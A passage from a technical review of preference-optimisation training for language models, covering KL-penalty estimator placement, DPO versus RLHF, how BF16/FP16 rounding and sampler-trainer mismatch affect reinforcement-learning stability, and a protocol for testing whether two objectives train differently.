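k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse in both models at every β. Shah and colleagues attribute this to high bias and variance. The reversed sign in the two-response example suggests a more specific cause, since this penalty can reward the policy for moving away from the reference. k1 as a loss made training unstable for Llama at three of the four values of β and for Qwen at some of them. Where those runs stayed stable, they performed like runs with no penalty, as the zero mean gradient predicts.

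The other two placements were stable, and k1 in the reward gave better models than k3 as a loss. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average relative advantage of k1 in the reward was 6.2% on two mathematics tests and 19.1% on university-level physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the advantage was larger on mathematics (15.9%) than on science (3.7%).

Shah and colleagues conclude that unbiased gradients should be the default. Their results justify avoiding k3 in the reward and k1 as a loss, but the comparison between the two stable placements, k1 in the reward and k3 as a loss, is less clear. At the same β, the two penalties can differ in strength as well as direction. Both placements did better with a lower β, and the k3 loss might have matched the k1 reward at a value below 0.05. Tang and Munos avoided this problem by comparing policies at equal divergence from the reference, and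 found little difference between k3 and the correct gradient. In Shah and colleagues' runs, the k1 reward also penalises early tokens for later divergence, while the k3 loss does not, so the swapped divergence may not account for the whole gap.

*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports an experiment that favoured k2 as a loss for diffusion language models, which generate text by gradually refining many tokens at once. Gradients were steady with k2 but spiked suddenly with k3. The formulas suggest this is because k3 makes a huge update when the policy produces a rare response that is much less likely under the policy than under the reference. If the reference gives a response a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.001, the factor in front of ∇log π is about −6 for k2 and −499 for k3.

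### Samples from an older policy

All the gradients above assume that the current policy produced the samples. Large training systems often save time by generating responses with a copy of the policy that is several updates old, which breaks this assumption. Even samples generated with the current weights can be slightly off-policy if the sampling and training software compute different probabilities.

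In an extreme case, the policy in the two-response example has moved to 0.9 and 0.1 but the samples still come from the reference. The mean gradients of the three losses are then −0.40 for k1, 0.75 for k2 and 1.82 for k3, while the correct value is still 0.198. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* also notes that k2's gradient becomes biased on old samples, though generally less biased than the gradients of k1 and k3.

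k1 now has the wrong sign, because minimising it on a fixed set of responses simply makes those responses less probable. The estimate can keep falling without limit, even though a true KL divergence is never negative. This may explain why the diffusion experiment's k1 estimate became strongly negative while its gradients grew out of control.

One remedy is to multiply each estimate by π(y | x)/π_old(y | x), where π_old is the policy that produced the samples, and differentiate the product. The ratio corrects for how often each response appears, and its gradient supplies the term that automatic differentiation omits. In the extreme case, applying this remedy to k1 restores the gradient of 0.198. For long responses, however, the ratio is a product of many token ratios and can vary enormously. Shah and colleagues note that practical systems therefore use token-level ratios or none, which introduces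 some bias.

In their own tests with old samples, they trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a number puzzle, with β = 0.005. Training was unstable with no penalty, with k1 as a loss, or with k3 in the reward. It was stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 as a loss, although neither gradient is exact on old samples. A penalty can therefore keep training stable even if it doesn't accurately estimate the intended one.

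### Why a reward model could be redundant

With a corrected gradient estimator, practitioners still have to choose between RLHF and DPO. A simplified version of Swamy and colleagues' equivalence proof, with no reference policy and β = 1, shows why the two can lead to the same policy.

Any policy p supplies a reward function, log p(y | x). DPO without a reference finds the policy whose log-probabilities best explain the annotators' choices. RLHF first fits a separate reward model to the same choices. If this model can express the same functions, its best fit is also log p, apart from a constant for each prompt that cancels within pairs. Reinforcement learning then maximises the average reward plus the policy's entropy:

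E[log p(y | x)] − E[log π(y | x)] = −KL(π ‖ p)

This is largest at π = p, so reinforcement learning only recovers the policy that the reward model already contained.

The argument holds for any number of preference pairs, even if they cover few of the possible responses. But it equates two sets of optima, and these can be large when there is little data, because many reward functions fit the votes equally well. The two routes may then lead to different optima, as in the three-response example from Xu and colleagues, where DPO can favour a response that nobody compared.

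A limited model breaks the equivalence more directly, as Shi and colleagues showed in their comparison. The resulting gap would remain even with exact gradients and unlimited training, whereas these would close a gap caused only by a faulty KL estimator, because both runs would then follow the gradient of the same objective.

### Testing explanations for RLHF's advantage

Swamy and colleagues investigated why RLHF nevertheless tends to do better in practice. They used Reddit summaries and Pythia, a family of small open models, and started the policy and the reward model from the same checkpoint with the same preference data. They trained both versions with the DPO loss to avoid comparing two optimisers.

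The offline version trained on the original pairs. The online version sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, ranked them with the reward model and trained on the best and the worst. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a reward model and new samples, and does not compare DPO with PPO. With GPT-4o as the judge and three training seeds, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant with smaller fractions of the training data. A round of online training also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, without new human votes.

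They considered five explanations and found each of them insufficient:

| Proposed advantage of the online version | Evidence against it as the full explanation |
|---|---|
| The policy's own samples are more informative | The reward model that labels them learned from the same human votes |
| It keeps the policy closer to the reference | Both versions used the same regulariser |
| Extra samples make optimisation easier | Almost tripling the online training set barely raised the win rate |
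| Reward models benefit more from varied data | An online round still helped when all the data came from one policy |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses | They also predicted familiar pairs better, which itself needs explaining |

The argument against the first explanation is the weakest. The new labels add no information about human preferences beyond the original votes, but redundant data can still change a training run. DPO on fixed pairs can move probability to responses outside those pairs, as happened in the cases of likelihood displacement. New samples would include such responses once they became common, and the reward model could give them low scores. The test with extra prompts doesn't rule this out, because the smaller online dataset already contained the policy's own samples.

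New samples don't always help. SPIN treats a human-written answer as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. Swamy and colleagues prove that with a linear link function, SPIN's mean gradient equals that of ordinary fine-tuning on the human answers. The model's own answers contribute only the gradient of k1, which is zero on average.

Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model scores a finished text, while a policy writes one token at a time, so the probability it gives to the first token has to reflect the rewards of every summary that could follow. The explanation relies on implicit regularisation, because it assumes that training tends to find simple functions first. If so, the reward model will learn a simple rule from limited data, and the online stage then searches only among policies that are optimal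 for simple rules, whereas offline DPO has to search among all policies.

Two results fit this account. Reward models predicted held-out preferences better than policies trained on the same pairs. A reward model much smaller than the policy also picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as one the size of the policy, which suggests that judging summaries doesn't require a large model.

Swamy and colleagues then removed the supposed advantage in two ways. When they limited summaries to two words, which makes writing about as simple as judging, an online round improved the win rate by at most about one point. When they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for word overlap with a reference summary, an online round brought no improvement. To judge by ROUGE-L, a reward model has to encode the reference summary, and a model that encodes it could write it out.

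Both predictions came true, but neither test isolates the effect of simplicity. A reward model that had learned ROUGE-L badly would also have failed to improve the policy. The two-word task used new data with GPT-4o's preferences instead of human ones, and the task may have left less room for improvement. The hypothesis also predicts that the gap closes with enough data, but the dataset was too small to show this. The hypothesis remains a plausible explanation for summarisation with small models, but the experiments are better evidence that the gap exists than of its cause.

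### A disputed condition on the reference

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* attributes the difference between the two methods to the reference policy. Its condition for equivalence fails when the reference policy gives a rejected response so much more probability than the preferred one that the RLHF optimum still ranks the rejected response higher. However, an appendix notes that the algebra behind DPO holds in that case too.

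The proof that the objectives differ starts from the RLHF optimum, raises the margin slightly and shows that the DPO loss falls. It assumes that every vote on the pair goes the same way, and the reference's preference doesn't appear in its final formula. The proof that the objectives agree under the condition assumes that votes are split as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The proofs therefore reach different results because they assume different votes, not because of the reference.

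The paper reports that 45.5% of pairs violate the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. The average reward difference divided by β was only 0.20, while the reference model's log-probability gap between the two responses had a standard deviation of 46.7. The violation rate is therefore almost the same as the share of pairs in which the reference model gives the rejected response a higher total log-probability. A difference in length alone can make the rejected response's total higher. If tokens in both responses have an average log-probability of −0.5, a rejected response that is 100 tokens shorter has a total log-probability 50 higher.

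The reward scale is also doubtful. An average of 0.20 at β = 0.1 means a reward difference of 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators would then agree with the label only 50.5% of the time.

The paper identifies a practical difficulty with finite training. To overturn a lead of 50, DPO must reach Δ = 50, where its gradient at β = 0.1 is about a seventy-fifth of its initial size. When training stops, the loss may be much lower, but the model may still give the rejected response a higher probability. The RLHF optimum would also favour the rejected response if the reward difference were 1, because the optimal Δ would be only 10.

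To study poor reference models, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained it on the remaining pairs with either DPO or their own method, which subtracts a margin inside the logistic function. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0% respectively for DPO, and 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3% for the new method. DPO also left more pairs in the wrong order.

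This is a large advantage, but the experiment included no RLHF run, so it can't show that DPO and RLHF diverged. The new method changes the objective by design. Its published formula is also hard to connect with the results, because the added margin is proportional to the sum of 1/π_ref for the two responses. For a response with a log-probability of −200, 1/π_ref is about 10⁸⁷. With the paper's proportionality constant of 0.25, every such pair would keep its maximum gradient throughout training, and the loss would be practically linear in Δ. Either the code computes a different margin, or the results come from a constant slope and not from a margin that adapts to each pair.

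## Rounding error and number formats

The comparisons so far have mostly assumed exact arithmetic. But a computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits and rounds off whatever doesn't fit, which causes the numerical effects that Gaikwad names.

### Range, spacing and the order of additions

Floating-point numbers use a binary form of scientific notation. Each has a sign, an exponent that gives its rough size, and a fraction that gives its digits. More exponent bits widen the range, and more fraction bits put neighbouring values closer together. FP32 has 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, FP16 has 5 and 10, and BF16 has 8 and 7.

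| | FP32 | FP16 | BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest value | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 65,504 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| Smallest positive value at full precision | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| Spacing near 0.02 | 0.000000002 | 0.000015 | 0.00012 |
| Spacing just above 1 | 0.0000001 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Spacing near 300 | 0.00003 | 0.25 | 2 |

The spacing between representable values doubles at every power of two, so it is roughly proportional to the size of the number. After 256, the next values in BF16 are 258 and 260.

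Most training code uses FP16 or BF16 for the large matrix multiplications, which graphics processors perform much faster in 16 bits, and FP32 for a few sensitive steps. BF16 became the usual 16-bit choice for language models because its range matches FP32's, so values rarely overflow.

Because of rounding, the order of additions can change the total. In BF16, 256 + 1 gives 256, because 257 lies halfway between the representable values 256 and 258, and the tie rounds to 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again, but adding the two ones first and then adding 256 gives 258. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an example with eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals, all close to zero.

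### Rounding inside the preference loss

The DPO margin is a small difference between large numbers, so it is especially sensitive to rounding. Suppose the policy gives a response a log-probability of −301.2 and the reference gives it −302.9. The true log-ratio is 1.7. If the code stores both values in BF16, each becomes −302 and the log-ratio is zero. FP16 gives 1.75, and FP32 is correct to about four decimal places.

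Δ combines four log-probabilities. Near −300, BF16 rounding can put each of them off by up to 1, so Δ can be off by up to 4. This has a fairly small effect on DPO. At β = 0.1 and a true Δ of zero, an error of 4 changes the pair's logistic weight from 0.50 to 0.40 or 0.60, but the direction of the pair's gradient stays the same. IPO is more sensitive because the error can reverse its gradient. With summed log-probabilities and β = 0.1, its target for Δ is 5, so if the true Δ is 3 and the computed one is 7, IPO lowers a margin that it should raise.

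These errors cancel at the first step if the same code computes both models' log-probabilities, because identical inputs round identically. Dividing by length before rounding doesn't help either loss. A total of −300 over 200 tokens is −1.5 per token, where BF16 values are 0.0078 apart, and that spacing still amounts to about 1.6 nats when multiplied by 200 to recover the total.

Keeping the running total in BF16 would be worse. With token log-probabilities of −0.4, the total stops at −128, because the next BF16 value is −129 and each further token moves the sum less than halfway to it. A 1,000-token response would then have a computed log-probability of −128 instead of −400. Summation routines normally prevent this by accumulating in FP32. Code that then rounds the total to BF16 still discards digits needed to compute the margin, and converting back to FP32 doesn't recover them.

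The log-sigmoid causes trouble at the other end of the calculation. With u = βΔ, the obvious way to compute the DPO loss is to evaluate σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) and take its logarithm. At u = −100 this requires e¹⁰⁰, about 3 × 10⁴³, which is beyond FP32's range. The computer replaces it with infinity, σ becomes zero and the loss becomes infinite. An equivalent formula avoids large exponentials:

−log σ(u) = max(−u, 0) + log(1 + e^(−|u|))

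Libraries compute the last term with a special function that stays accurate when the exponential is tiny. In FP32 the two methods give:

| u | Exact loss | Loss from the obvious formula | Loss from the stable formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 100 | infinite | 100 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 0 | 0.000000002 |

The gradients differ too. At u = −100, automatic differentiation of the obvious formula multiplies infinity by zero and returns "not a number", which spreads to the weights at the next update. At large positive u, σ rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient becomes zero. For β = 0.1, this happens when Δ reaches about 173 in FP32 and about 62 in BF16. On separable preferences, DPO with the obvious formula would therefore stop widening a margin that exact DPO would widen forever.

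The code printed with Rafailov and colleagues' paper calls PyTorch's built-in log-sigmoid, which uses the stable formula. This may be why DPO code seems to have no well-documented case of such a failure. The documented rounding faults come from reinforcement learning.

### Updates and gradients that are too small

A weight update adds a small number to a much larger one. Near 0.02, BF16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of less than 0.00006 rounds back to the old value. Adam's steps are about as large as the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.0000005, a plausible value for DPO, a weight of 0.02 stored only in BF16 never changes, however many steps the run takes.

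The usual remedy is to keep a second copy of the weights in FP32, called master weights. The optimiser updates the master weights, and the software rounds them to BF16 for each forward pass. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this standard practice for all language-model training. The rounded weight changes after about 120 steps in the same direction, when the master weight crosses the midpoint between two BF16 values. Until then, the model computes the loss with the old value.

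Gradients can also be too small to store, mainly in FP16. Its smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and anything below half of that rounds to zero. DPO's initial gradient is proportional to β, so a small β makes this more likely. In Kruzhilov's Qwen run on UltraFeedback, a typical initial gradient was about 0.015 after division by β. At β = 0.01, the actual gradient is 0.00015, which FP16 can represent. At β = 10⁻⁶, it is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, which rounds to zero.

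Loss scaling solves this by multiplying the loss by a constant such as 1,024 before computing gradients. The gradient of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ becomes 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which FP16 can store. The software then converts it to FP32 and divides by 1,024 before the optimiser uses it. The scaled loss is scale-equivalent to the original, and in exact arithmetic the division would completely undo the scaling, so the procedure helps only because FP16 has a limited range.

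The scaling factor can also be too large. A gradient of 100 multiplied by 1,024 exceeds 65,504 and becomes infinite. Modern software then skips the step and lowers the factor, and raises it again after a period without overflow. Losses that differ only in scale can therefore also train differently because they skip different steps. At β = 0.01, the gradients of Kruzhilov's normalised loss are 100 times as large as those of the standard loss, so they overflow at a scaling factor one hundredth the size, and training may skip steps that the standard loss would take.

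Scaling factors are usually powers of two, because multiplying by a power of two changes only the exponent and adds no rounding error. Under Kruzhilov's matching rule for SGD, the standard and normalised losses give algebraically identical steps. The computed steps can agree to the last bit when β = 1/128, which is a power of two, but at β = 0.01 they round differently and the weights drift slightly apart.

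### When sampling and training code disagree

Rounding has attracted the most attention in reinforcement learning, where two programs run the same model. An inference engine such as vLLM generates responses quickly, and a separate training program recomputes their log-probabilities to obtain gradients. The engine produces tokens one at a time, while the trainer processes a whole response in parallel. The programs also use different kernels (GPU routines) and may split the model across processors differently. They therefore add numbers in different orders and round at different points.

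Small differences in log-probability add up over a long response. If the trainer's log-probabilities are higher than the sampler's by an average of 0.001 per token, the totals for an 8,000-token response differ by 8 nats, so the trainer gives the response a probability about 3,000 times higher. This mismatch biases the policy gradient in the same way as using samples from an older policy.

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, traced the problem to BF16 and tested a simple remedy, using FP16 in both programs. FP16 has three more fraction bits than BF16, which makes its rounding errors about eight times smaller. On competition mathematics problems, the mismatch over whole responses was about 24 times smaller with FP16. The format made little difference to the model's performance before training, so any large gap after training must come from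 the training. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the untrained model scored 62.4% in BF16, 63.1% in FP16 and 62.4% in FP32 on one of the two tests.

Their main experiment used a dataset on which a sound algorithm should succeed almost completely. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, attempt each problem in the MATH dataset 40 times and kept the 1,460 problems it solved between 20% and 80% of the time. They then trained the model on these problems with several algorithms in two separate codebases. Some of the algorithms correct for the mismatch by reweighting tokens or whole responses by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's.

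| Format and method | Best training accuracy | Course of training |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, GRPO | 73% and 84% in the two codebases | collapsed |
| BF16, GRPO with reweighted tokens | 82% and 88% | collapsed |
| BF16, GRPO with reweighted responses | 95% | stable but slow |
| FP16 | 99% | stable |

On AIME 2024, a separate set of competition problems, the stable BF16 method reached 34% and FP16 reached 39%. With FP16, the choice of algorithm hardly mattered, and a basic policy gradient with importance weights did better than every corrected method in BF16.

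Qi and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings. With BF16, LoRA training of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model collapsed after about 600 steps, and training of OctoThinker-3B, a relative of Llama, became unstable after about 150. The FP16 runs of both models stayed stable. With FP16, rewards also rose faster for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and training was more stable for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, and a small rounding difference can change which ones.

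They also varied the two programs' formats separately. BF16 training became fully stable when the sampler used FP32, although sampling then took nearly three times as long. This supports their explanation, but it may not isolate the effect of the mismatch, because an FP32 sampler can also receive small weight updates that a BF16 sampler would round away.

In *Relax*, a report on a reinforcement-learning system, Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2026) compared BF16 and FP16 on Qwen3-4B. The average gap between the trainer's and the sampler's log-probabilities was 0.0122 in BF16 and 0.0016 in FP16. This ratio of 7.6 is close to the factor of eight expected from FP16's three extra bits of precision. Early learning was faster with FP16, with the reward becoming positive after about 15 steps rather than about 30, but the final rewards were similar.

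### How a precision gap stops learning

A more precise trainer can make training worse if the sampler stays in BF16. Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) describes such a failure in its GRPO code. In the deliberately trivial task, shorter responses earned higher rewards, so Qwen3-0.6B only had to learn to stop immediately.

| Stored weights | Trainer's calculations | Sampler | Learning rate | Did it learn? |
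|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | BF16 | BF16 | 10⁻⁶ | yes |
| FP32 | FP32 | BF16 | 10⁻⁶ | no |
| FP32 | FP32 | BF16 | 10⁻⁵ | yes |
| FP32 | FP32 | FP32 | 10⁻⁶ | yes |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | 10⁻⁶ | no |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | 10⁻⁵ | yes |
| FP16 | FP16 | FP16 | 10⁻⁶ | yes |

When the weights were stored only in BF16, most updates at the lower learning rate were too small to change them, and raising the learning rate tenfold fixed this. Hugging Face traced the failure with an FP32 trainer and a BF16 sampler to a different cause, clipping.

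GRPO, like PPO, compares each token's current probability with its probability when the sampler produced it. If the ratio is above 1.2 for a token that training should encourage, or below 0.8 for one that it should discourage, the token is clipped, meaning that its gradient becomes zero. A precision gap of 0.25 in log-probability gives a ratio of 1.28 for a token whose probability hasn't changed, so a token that training should encourage is clipped before it has improved. At the third step, this run clipped 13.5% of tokens, compared with 1.0% in the run with matching formats.

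Two interventions support this explanation. Learning resumed when the researchers widened the clipping range so far that clipping had no effect, even though the precision gap remained in the loss. It also resumed when they computed the ratio in BF16 and kept the FP32 gradients. The gradients were therefore good enough to learn from, and learning had stopped because the clipping threshold turned a small numerical error into a missing update.

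A bug in verl-omni, a reinforcement-learning library for models that generate images and other media, had a similar cause. According to verl-omni's *Common Pitfalls*, one mode of the software stored intermediate results in BF16, and the trainer later used them to recompute log-probabilities in FP32. At the first step, the average probability ratio should have been almost exactly 1, but it was consistently below 1, and all the clipping was on the low side.

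### Is the mismatch the whole explanation?

Other researchers have had mixed results with FP16. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that it greatly reduced the mismatch. When combined with a fix for another rounding problem, it also made the variety of Qwen3-8B's outputs increase instead of collapsing. But in *Beyond Precision* (2026), an FP16 run collapsed much as the BF16 runs had. Lowering the learning rate on a schedule triggered by response length stabilised it. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model trained in BF16, with only a few operations switched to FP32 in both programs. It states that this gave close enough agreement for stable training and preserved BF16's range.

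In *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 1,460 problems as Qi and colleagues. But in their set-up, BF16 training collapsed only when vLLM used TorchInductor, a compiler that speeds up the model's operations. Turning off its optimisations prevented the collapse and slowed each training step by less than 2%. BF16 alone was therefore not enough to cause the collapse, which also depended on how the sampler carried out its calculations.

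They then eliminated the mismatch by making both programs produce log-probabilities that were identical to the last bit. FP16 still learned faster than BF16 at the same learning rate. They propose that the remaining cause is small updates being lost to rounding in BF16. The median weight in the model's main layers has a magnitude of 0.025. At that size, a BF16 value changes only after a net update of about 0.00006, and Adam's steps were about 0.000001. After four steps, 1.16% of the BF16 weights had changed, compared with 9.21% of the FP16 weights.

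To test this, Nazemi and colleagues simulated formats with BF16's exponent and 8, 9 or 10 fraction bits. Each extra bit sped up learning, and the 10-bit run closely followed FP16. Doubling the BF16 learning rate also closed the gap, but at high rewards the policy had then moved about 1.5 times as far from the reference, as measured by a k3 estimate of the KL divergence.

Their preferred remedy is stochastic rounding. If a master weight lies 30% of the way from one BF16 value to the next, the software rounds it up with 30% probability and down with 70%. The rounded weight then equals the master weight on average, so even a tiny update has some effect. BF16 with stochastic rounding matched FP16's rewards for models with 1.5, 14 and 30 billion parameters. On AIME, ordinary BF16 usually caught up later in training, as it did in *Relax*.

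Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, measured the same effect on Qwen3-1.7B. Only 0.4% to 0.5% of the sampler's weights changed at each step, and its policy lagged the master weights by an estimated 50 to 150 steps. The usual check, which compares the trainer's log-probabilities with the sampler's, does not detect this lag because both programs round the same master weights. The gap between trainer and sampler stayed near 0.01 per token throughout training, while the gap between the master weights and the sampler grew to between 0.10 and 0.45.

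As a result, a saved FP32 checkpoint can behave differently from the model tested during training. In one run, the BF16 copy solved 59.8% of HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, while the FP32 master weights solved 9.1%. Converting a master checkpoint to FP16 has a similar effect, because FP16 keeps part of the difference that BF16 rounds away. One checkpoint scored 58.5% in BF16 and 16.5% in FP16.

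Stochastic rounding worked only when the trainer computed its loss on the same rounded weights that the sampler used. In 25 pairs of runs, this combination beat ordinary rounding by more than one point in 18, was within one point in six and was behind in one. The average gain was 6.1 points. The models had at most four billion parameters, and several configurations had only one seed. Gao and Gao estimate the standard error of a single difference at 3 to 6 points, so the overall pattern is stronger evidence than most of the individual comparisons.

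In the exception, rounding acted as an implicit regulariser. On a task about functions of lists, accuracy reached 66.8% with ordinary rounding and 52.3% with stochastic rounding. The model trained with stochastic rounding quickly learned to give bare answers. With ordinary rounding, the lag delayed any such change, and the model kept writing out its reasoning. When the researchers deliberately added lag by giving the sampler a rounded moving average of the master weights, accuracy rose to about 71%.

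Lost updates may restrain training in other settings too. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a pilot on a robot-control model in which FP32 master weights did not prevent collapse. The paper's interpretation is that the learning rate took full effect once the rounding was removed. The pilot ran only one seed for each of its two configurations, so the result is only suggestive.

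FP16 also has practical limits. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends BF16 for reinforcement learning because sudden large gradients often make loss scaling fail. Nazemi and colleagues had this problem with a 397-billion-parameter model on software-engineering tasks, where FP16 overflowed frequently even at a scaling factor of 1,024. Each overflow meant skipping a training step and wasting the responses generated for it. On balance, the evidence suggests that BF16 slows learning at low learning rates and can contribute to collapse, but collapse also depends on the software, the learning rate and the algorithm.

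All these experiments used reinforcement learning, and their effect sizes are not estimates for DPO, because ordinary DPO has no sampler and no clipping threshold. The closest DPO counterpart to the mismatch occurs when a developer precomputes the reference's log-probabilities with different software or a different number format. The initial Δ is then not exactly zero, but an error of 3 nats at β = 0.1 would change a pair's initial weight only from 0.50 to 0.43.

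Lost updates are the more plausible concern, because they require only small steps and rounding to the nearest value. DPO meets both conditions when it uses FP32 master weights, BF16 forward passes and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ or less. LoRA should reduce the problem, since one of its added matrices normally starts at zero and its learning rate is usually higher.

### The same calculation in a different batch

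Even a single program can give different results for the same input. When a language model generates text, the result for one prompt can depend on how many other prompts the computer processes with it. Such differences are often blamed on the cores of a graphics processor, which finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they arrive. Thinking Machines showed that this is not the main cause in text generation, because the kernels involved give identical results when they repeat an identical calculation.

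This happens because kernels divide the work differently depending on the batch size. With a large batch, each core can add up all the numbers for its own part of the output. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split one long sum among several cores and then combine the partial sums. That changes the order of the additions and hence the rounding. A public server batches requests that arrive together, so its load affects each user's result.

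When two tokens have almost the same probability, a small difference can change which one is chosen, and all the text after it can then differ too. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 distinct completions from 1,000 identical requests, although the model always chose the most probable token. With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. The fixed order slowed generation from 26 to 42 seconds in a speed test.

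Developers have since extended this to whole training runs. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes batch-invariant kernels for SGLang, another inference engine, and reports that two independent reinforcement-learning runs on Qwen3-8B produced identical training curves. For their comparison without a mismatch, Nazemi and colleagues used such kernels and also had to align the arithmetic of the sampler and the trainer. Making a run repeatable doesn't make its arithmetic more accurate, and models trained in BF16 still learned more slowly in that comparison than those trained in FP16.

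In DPO, the number of pairs processed together can change when, for example, training moves to a processor with more memory. The averages in the formula stay the same, but the kernels may add numbers in a different order. Using more processors can also change the order in which the software adds up the gradients.

In the backward pass, which computes the gradients, rounding error can depend on the order in which cores finish. The fastest versions of FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel, let several cores add to the same gradient as they finish. Two DPO runs with the same loss, seed, data order and hardware can therefore start to differ at the first update, which limits how small a difference between two losses an experiment can detect.

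## How to test whether two objectives train differently

Two runs with different objectives can give different results because of the objectives, a coding error, random variation between runs or unequal tuning. The seven steps below separate these causes, starting with the checks that need the least compute. The first three need no complete training run, and the later ones need dozens. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments, one training run of a model with three to eight billion parameters took three to six hours on eight A100 GPUs, or one to two GPU-days.

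### Step 1: Compare the marginal gradients on paper

Write both losses as functions of Δ, differentiate them and divide one derivative by the other. Three margins are enough to expose most differences. With β = 0.1 unless stated otherwise, the ratios to DPO's marginal gradient are:

| Loss compared with DPO | Δ = −50 | Δ = 0 | Δ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruzhilov's normalised loss | 10 | 10 | 10 |
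| DPO with β = 0.2 | 2.01 | 2 | 0.014 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | −14 |
| IPO | 1,107 | 200 | −134,000 |

Two losses are scale-equivalent if the ratio of their derivatives with respect to the margin is the same positive number at every margin and for every pair. Only the normalised loss meets this condition. A positive ratio that varies means the losses weight pairs differently. A negative ratio means one loss raises a margin that the other lowers.

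The condition "for every pair" matters for losses with soft labels. GAPO, one of eleven related methods whose marginal gradients Kruzhilov lists, replaces β with β(2p̂ − 1), where p̂ is the estimated probability that an annotator prefers the chosen response. At β = 0.1, the effective β is 0.09 for a pair with p̂ = 0.95 and 0.05 for a pair with p̂ = 0.75, so the ratio of GAPO's gradient to DPO's differs between the two pairs even at Δ = 0.

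Some losses, such as KTO, score each response separately and can't be written in terms of Δ. Comparing them requires two derivatives, one with respect to each response's log-probability. If two objectives fail this step, they differ, and the remaining steps test whether the difference matters.

### Step 2: Compare gradients on one fixed batch

The code for a loss may not match its written formula. You can check this by loading the same weights for both losses, switching off dropout (the random disabling of parts of a network during training), and computing both gradients on the same pairs in FP32 or higher precision. Then you can record the two losses, the cosine of the angle between the gradients, and the ratio of their lengths.

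At the start of training, the policy equals the reference and Δ = 0, so the DPO loss should be ln 2, or 0.693. IPO should start at 1/(4β²), which is 25 for β = 0.1. Any other value suggests that the policy and the reference are different checkpoints, or that the code computes their log-probabilities differently.

A correct starting loss rules out few other errors. DPO's loss starts at ln 2 for any β, whether the code sums or averages token log-probabilities, and even if it swaps the chosen and rejected responses. The angle between two objectives' gradients is also uninformative at the first step. When Δ = 0 for every pair, any loss that depends only on Δ and uses the same settings for all pairs gives them all the same weight, so the DPO and IPO gradients are exactly parallel.

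The comparison needs a second set of model weights at which the margins differ, such as a checkpoint from a short trial run. Suppose a batch has two pairs, with margins of 0 and 10, and their gradients of Δ are perpendicular and equally long. At β = 0.1, DPO weights these gradients by 0.050 and 0.027, while IPO weights them by 10 and −10, so the cosine between the two batch gradients is only 0.29. Another useful check at this checkpoint is to swap the responses, which should change the DPO loss of the second pair from 0.313 to 1.313.

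The code passes if the losses and the ratio of gradient lengths match the formulas at both sets of weights. For scale-equivalent losses, the cosine between the gradients should also be 1, up to rounding error. Computing one loss twice, with the pairs in a different order the second time, shows how much rounding error to allow. The gap between the two objectives should be no larger than the gap between these repeats.

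### Step 3: Compare one optimiser step, then a hundred

Start both runs from the same weights with an empty optimiser state and the same sequence of batches. If the losses are scale-equivalent, also match the learning rate, epsilon, clipping limit and weight decay by the rules for the optimiser. After one step, compare the changes in the weights, a and b, by the relative difference

‖a − b‖ / ‖a‖

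A value of 0 means the steps are identical, and a value of 1 means they differ by the length of a whole step.

Comparing only the first training step can miss a difference between two objectives for two reasons. First, the learning rate often starts at or near zero, and at zero the comparison always passes because neither objective changes the weights. Gorbatovski and colleagues, for example, raised the rate over the first 3% of training, which is about 14 of the 478 steps in one pass through UltraFeedback. Second, Adam's first step depends almost entirely on the sign of each weight's gradient. Since DPO and IPO start with parallel gradients, their first Adam steps are practically the same.

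The test therefore continues to a hundred steps, by which time the margins differ between pairs. Small rounding differences also grow over these steps, so the comparison needs control runs. These repeat the first objective with the pairs in each batch reordered, which changes only the rounding. Scale-equivalent losses pass if, after a hundred steps, their weights are no further apart than those of the control runs. Other losses pass if the margins have moved in the directions that the marginal gradients predict.

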